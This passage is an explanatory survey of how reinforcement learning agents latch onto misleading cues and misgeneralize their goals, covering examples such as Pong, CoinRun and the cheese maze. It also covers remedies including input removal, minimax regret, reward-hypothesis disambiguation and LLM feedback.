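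In one test, a learning agent drives behind a scripted car towards a traffic light. To produce a flawed policy, the researchers scrambled the light's colour during training, so the agent learned to copy the car in front. When that car ran a red light, the agent followed it. With a policy that observed the light but not the other car's action, the agent stopped.

The agent needs the other car's action to avoid a collision, so Gajcin and Dusparic retrained the agent with that action scrambled only at red lights, where the car now sometimes drove on. After this retraining, the method found no misleading cue.

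The demonstration is limited because the researchers knew which flaw they had created and decided by hand where each feature should count. They also compared only three sets of features. The six features in this game have 64 possible combinations, and 20 features would have more than a million.

### Information that a network does not use

A tester who finds a cue inside an agent's network, as in the earlier example of decoding partners' intentions, still has to show that it affects the agent's actions. Suppose one hidden value, $h_1$, records a partner's colour and another, $h_2$, records its past success. If the agent's tendency to follow is $0\cdot h_1+3h_2$, a decoder can read the colour perfectly from $h_1$, but colour has no effect on whether the agent follows. An auxiliary loss can produce such unused information because it trains the network to represent something whether or not the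 policy uses it.

Changing $h_1$ while the agent plays would settle the question. This is easier if the network has to estimate human-named concepts, such as a partner's position, before it chooses an action. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), overwriting an agent's estimate of a concept called "range" in a two-against-two game changed how often the agent tagged an opponent, so the estimate did influence its behaviour. The paper cautions that such concepts do not make the whole decision transparent. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* uses similar changes to find out which information about partners agents use to coordinate, and to identify agents that leave the work to others.

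Images that highlight the parts of a scene an agent seems to use can also mislead. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) examined agents trained to play Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. The highlighted areas suggested sensible reasons for the agent's actions, but when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could not catch the ball. The scripted opponent always followed the ball, so the agent had learned to locate the ball from the opponent's paddle.

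### Removing a misleading input

The most direct remedy for a misleading cue is to remove it. Delfosse and colleagues built a version of the Pong agent that receives a list of objects and calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network learned to choose actions from these relations, and they then converted it into a decision tree that a person can read. They removed the distance to the opponent's paddle from the inputs and report that this corrected the problem.

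The designer needs a reliable way to identify the objects and must know which relation to remove. The researchers took the object descriptions from the game itself, which a robot in a crowded room could not do. Removing the opponent's position also deprives the player of information it could use to aim the ball out of the opponent's reach.

In the boat race, hiding everyone's colour would remove less of the useful information, because the badges would still identify individual players. But if purple players also tended to start on the left, an agent that could no longer see colour might learn to use position instead.

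### Making cues come apart in training

A designer can leave a cue in place but change the training so that the cue no longer reliably predicts success. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compares two scripted opponents in Pong. One always follows the ball, and agents trained against it seem to use its paddle as a cue. The other moves at random when the ball is travelling away from it, which makes its paddle a less reliable cue. Learning was harder against the second opponent, and an agent still could not score more than 15 points after 10,000 training iterations.

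These experiments involve one learning agent and a scripted opponent. When several agents act at once, their actions may be correlated because they are responding to the same thing. If two expert drivers always brake for the same hazard, a model trained on recordings of them cannot learn what would happen if only one braked. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) separates the effects of different agents' actions by adding independent random changes to each agent's actions. It derives an upper limit on the model's error in new situations, proportional to $1/\sqrt{\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the changes, so making them four times as strong would halve the limit. The method improves a model of how the world responds to actions, but a policy trained with that model could still rely on the wrong cue.

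Conflicts between cues may also be too rare in training to change what an agent learns. If very few guides are wrong, as in the earlier example of an agent that can check its guide, training for the highest average return favours following the guide without checking.

Another approach is to minimize the agent's greatest regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in an environment, $e$, and the return of the agent's policy, $\pi$:

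$$\text{Regret}(\pi,e)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',e)-V(\pi,e)$$

Suppose checking and blind following are the only options. When the guide is right, checking earns 9.8 and blind following earns 10, so checking has a regret of 0.2. When the guide is wrong, checking earns −0.2 and blind following earns −10, so blind following has a regret of 9.8. Checking therefore has the lower maximum regret however rare wrong guides are, as long as the training environments include some.

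*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested this idea in single-agent grid worlds. Agents trained on randomly varied worlds still learned the wrong goal. Methods that look for worlds where the agent has high regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy with the lowest maximum regret.

### Keeping more than one reward hypothesis

If the training data fit two goals, an agent can keep both as possibilities instead of settling on one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun*, the single-agent video game described earlier. In that game, agents trained with the coin always at the right end learned to run right and ignore the coin.

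The agent trained in the usual levels and then explored 50 new ones, with the coin in random places and no reward. An algorithm called ACE compared the new images with those from training and produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at an example image for each and choose the intended one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

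| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximizes the average of both possible rewards | 65.42% |
| Maximizes the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

A single human choice therefore helped, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it also had extra practice in the new levels, so the gain may not come entirely from the better reward. The algorithm is proprietary, and the company that owns it tested it on only this game.

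For social cues, the person might compare a scene in which the agent follows a blue partner going the wrong way with one in which it follows a red partner going the right way. The designer would need recordings in which colour and success conflict, but would not need to know in advance that colour was the problem. The algorithm's candidate rewards would also have to include one for following successful partners.

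### Asking a language model

A language model might detect a misleading cue that the designer has missed. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) tests this on the single-agent maze game in which agents learn to go to the top right corner instead of to the cheese.

Researchers paused training two thirds of the way through, showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of the agent's behaviour, and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80 per cent of queries, its responses noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then recorded the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the better path in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

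Its results in new mazes were better than those of standard training for seven sizes of the area where the cheese appeared during training, and equal for three. The gain was largest at an intermediate size, and there was none when the area was so small that the cheese and the corner were indistinguishable. In 77 per cent of cases, the language model correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese, although it could solve only 10 per cent of mazes itself. A supervisor may therefore be able to recognize good behaviour that it cannot produce.

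The experiment is weaker evidence that a language model can find an unknown problem. In one example, the model listed eight possible weaknesses, including larger mazes and moving walls, but the researchers acted only on the location of the cheese, which earlier research had already identified as the problem. A designer without that knowledge would have to test every suggestion or guess which one mattered.

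### Cues nobody thought of

Each of these methods requires someone to notice a cue or create situations in which it conflicts with the intended one. This is especially hard with social behaviour because partners differ in many ways at once and their actions affect one another. *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference* (2025) notes that researchers have explored explicit causal methods, especially those for discovering which causes matter, less with several agents than with one.

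Broad variety in training reduces the need to guess which features will mislead an agent. Suppose partners differ in ten features, each with two possible values. There are 45 pairs of features that might always occur together, and a designer who suspects only colour and success will separate only that pair. Varying all ten features independently separates all 45. The agent can also still use every feature, including any that are useful only in some situations.

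But variety separates only the features that the designer or the training program varies, which is why the kitchen agent described earlier was unprepared for a partner who wanted only tomato soup. More variety can also slow learning, and the grid-world results show that random variety can still leave an agent with the wrong goal.

A designer can look for remaining problems by testing the agent with kinds of partner and environment that were left out of training. If the agent does well with its training partners but badly with a new group, it may depend on a cue that nobody has considered. The designer can then identify features that differ between the two groups and swap them one at a time.
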